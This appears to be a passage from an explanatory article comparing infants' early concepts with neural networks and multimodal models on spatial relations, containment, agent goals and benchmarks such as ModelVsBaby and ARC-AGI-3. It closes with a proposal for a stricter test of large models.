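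Relations between objects give a more favourable comparison. In *Spatial relation categorization in infants and deep neural networks*, the researchers used ordinary networks that had never been taught about relations. Each trial has three pictures. In the first, for example, a shape is above a bar. In the second it is still above the bar but has moved sideways, and in the third it is below. The network passes if its internal codes for the first two pictures are more similar than its codes for the first and third. One of the networks, trained with the label-free method DINO, gave these results:

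| Relation | Age at which infants succeed | Trained on ImageNet photographs | Trained on one child's video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above or below, same shape | 3–4 months | 93% | 99% |
| Above or below, new shape | 6–7 months | 82% | 98% |
| Between two bars, same shape | 6–7 months | 64% | 78% |
| Between two bars, new shape | 9–10 months | 57% | 76% |

Training on the child's video raised every score, and the conditions that infants master later were also harder for the network. However, the networks were tested only after training, so this match depends on the researchers' assumption that what a trained network does less reliably corresponds to what an infant learns later.

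A small change in training can also make networks perform differently from infants. Infants of three to four months distinguish left from right as readily as above from below, but most of the networks scored at or below chance on left and right. The cause was a routine training step that flips pictures at random to add variety, which teaches a network to treat a picture and its mirror image as the same. When the researchers trained a network without flipping, most of the deficit disappeared.

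The networks did not match infants on containment. Six-month-olds who have watched someone put an object into a container treat a view of the same event from a higher angle as more familiar than a view of the object behind the container. The trained networks matched this pattern only 39% of the time on average, because their codes mostly reflected how much of the object was visible. Yet a simple classifier trained on those codes could tell containment, support and "behind" apart almost perfectly, even with new containers and objects, so the codes contained the information even though the networks did not group the pictures by it. Part of the mismatch may arise because the infants saw the object being put in, while the networks were given only the final frame.

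In the 2025 study *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Yijiang Li and colleagues tested 230 much larger models on twelve abilities, from early ones such as object permanence to later ones such as reasoning about mechanical devices. The models did worse on the early abilities than on the later ones, which is close to the reverse of children's order, and increasing model size helped less with the early ones. The later abilities are probably easier to learn from text, because people write about how machines work far more often than they write that hidden objects still exist.

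### Other tests that are easy for people

Several newer tests measure basic visual abilities in people and models. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* describes the work behind one of them, ModelVsBaby, which is based on an experiment with young children. A child hears the name of one of eight familiar kinds of object and picks the matching picture from a small set. The pictures may be realistic, blurred, or reduced to silhouettes, simple solid parts or a few scattered patches of detail. Children recognised silhouettes about as well as realistic pictures and did worse in the other three conditions. Larger models generally do better, but their performance depends strongly on the type of picture. The pattern of scores across conditions is therefore a better measure of how closely a model resembles children than its average score. A model could match the children's average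 by doing well on scattered patches and poorly on silhouettes, which would mean that it recognised objects very differently.

The choice of questions also affects the scores. A test built from questions that models have already got wrong concentrates on their weaknesses. If most of the mistakes on such a test were failures of perception, that would support Treger and Ullman's suggestion to put early concepts in the visual part of a model. However, a model can fail to make out what is in a picture without failing to understand objects or agents.

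ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is closer to the idea of core knowledge. It consists of small game-like worlds without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The designers meant them to require only basic assumptions of the kind Spelke describes, about things like objects, simple geometry and agents, and no language or specialist knowledge. Scores on such tests can depend on the software around a model as well as the model itself, so comparisons should use the same setup for every model.

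### Success without infant-like training

Newer models generally did better than older ones on the Woodward test. Companies disclose little about how they train their models, but nothing public indicates that this progress came from teaching objects, agents and goals before harder things. The best models' scores are therefore some evidence that a model can match adults on a test of early concepts without deliberately infant-like training. Anyone who proposes such training now has to show that it has some other benefit, such as needing less data, reducing careless errors or producing more human-like behaviour. Progress is also uneven, since the best models still do much worse than people on the impossible events of IntPhys 2.

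These models may have acquired early concepts during training, so their high scores don't mean that the concepts are useless to them. If they did acquire them, the dispute is about the most efficient way to get the concepts into a model, not whether models need them.

The amount of training differs enormously between models and infants. Treger and Ullman point out that large models may learn from trillions of pieces of text and billions of captioned pictures. Even the small networks for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark trained on thousands of animations, while infants needed only the eight familiarisation videos to form an expectation about an unfamiliar shape. The infants had also had eleven months of ordinary life, which Gandhi and colleagues take into account by allowing models any amount or kind of earlier training. A fair comparison of efficiency would count all the experience of both infants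 and models, but nobody has a good way to convert a month of a baby's life into an amount of video and text.

A language model may also have learned the result of Woodward's experiment from text, since many articles and textbooks explain that infants expect a person to reach for the same object after the objects swap places. Treger and Ullman's videos arranged icons into new scenes, but the design is still recognisable. Their actors were girls, dogs and other things whose habits people often describe, which gives a model help that an infant doesn't have when watching a plain box start to move by itself.

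Researchers could therefore base a stricter test of the large models on Luo and Baillargeon's box. The actor would be an unfamiliar shape, and the only clue to its nature would be whether it moved by itself or was pushed. The same shape would appear in both roles, so neither its looks nor its name could reveal the answer. Treger and Ullman asked the adults and the models to explain their choices, and doing so here would help to show whether a correct answer was based on the movement. Researchers could also vary how many demonstrations each model receives, since five-month-olds manage with very few.
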